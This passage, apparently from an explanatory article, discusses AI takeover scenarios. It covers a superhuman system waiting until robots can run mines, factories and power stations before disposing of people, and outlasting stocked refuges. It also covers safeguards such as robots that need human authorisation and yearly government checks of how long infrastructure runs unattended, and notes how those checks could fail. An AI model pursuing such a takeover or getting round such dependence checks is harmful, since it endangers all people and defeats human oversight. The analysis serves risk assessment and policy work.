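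Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superhuman system to be able to solve this problem. It could wait until robots could run the mines, factories and power stations, or keep some people working until then, which would be consistent with the Observatory's account of a takeover. After that, the system could wait for a refuge's supplies to run out, so stocking more would only delay the occupants' deaths.

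The RAND team treats an AI's ability to operate without people as a separate and difficult requirement, and Gruetzemacher's plans for robots and power stations are meant to keep it difficult. If robots stopped working without regular authorisation from people, an AI that killed everyone would also lose its workforce. This protection would fail if companies removed the human checks to save money, or if the AI learned to build its own robots.

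Governments can monitor this dependence more easily than they can estimate the chance of extinction. Each year, they could assess how long a power station, a chip factory or a large data centre would keep running if nobody came to work. If that time rose from days to years across the whole supply chain, a refuge stocked for five years would be much less likely to save its occupants.
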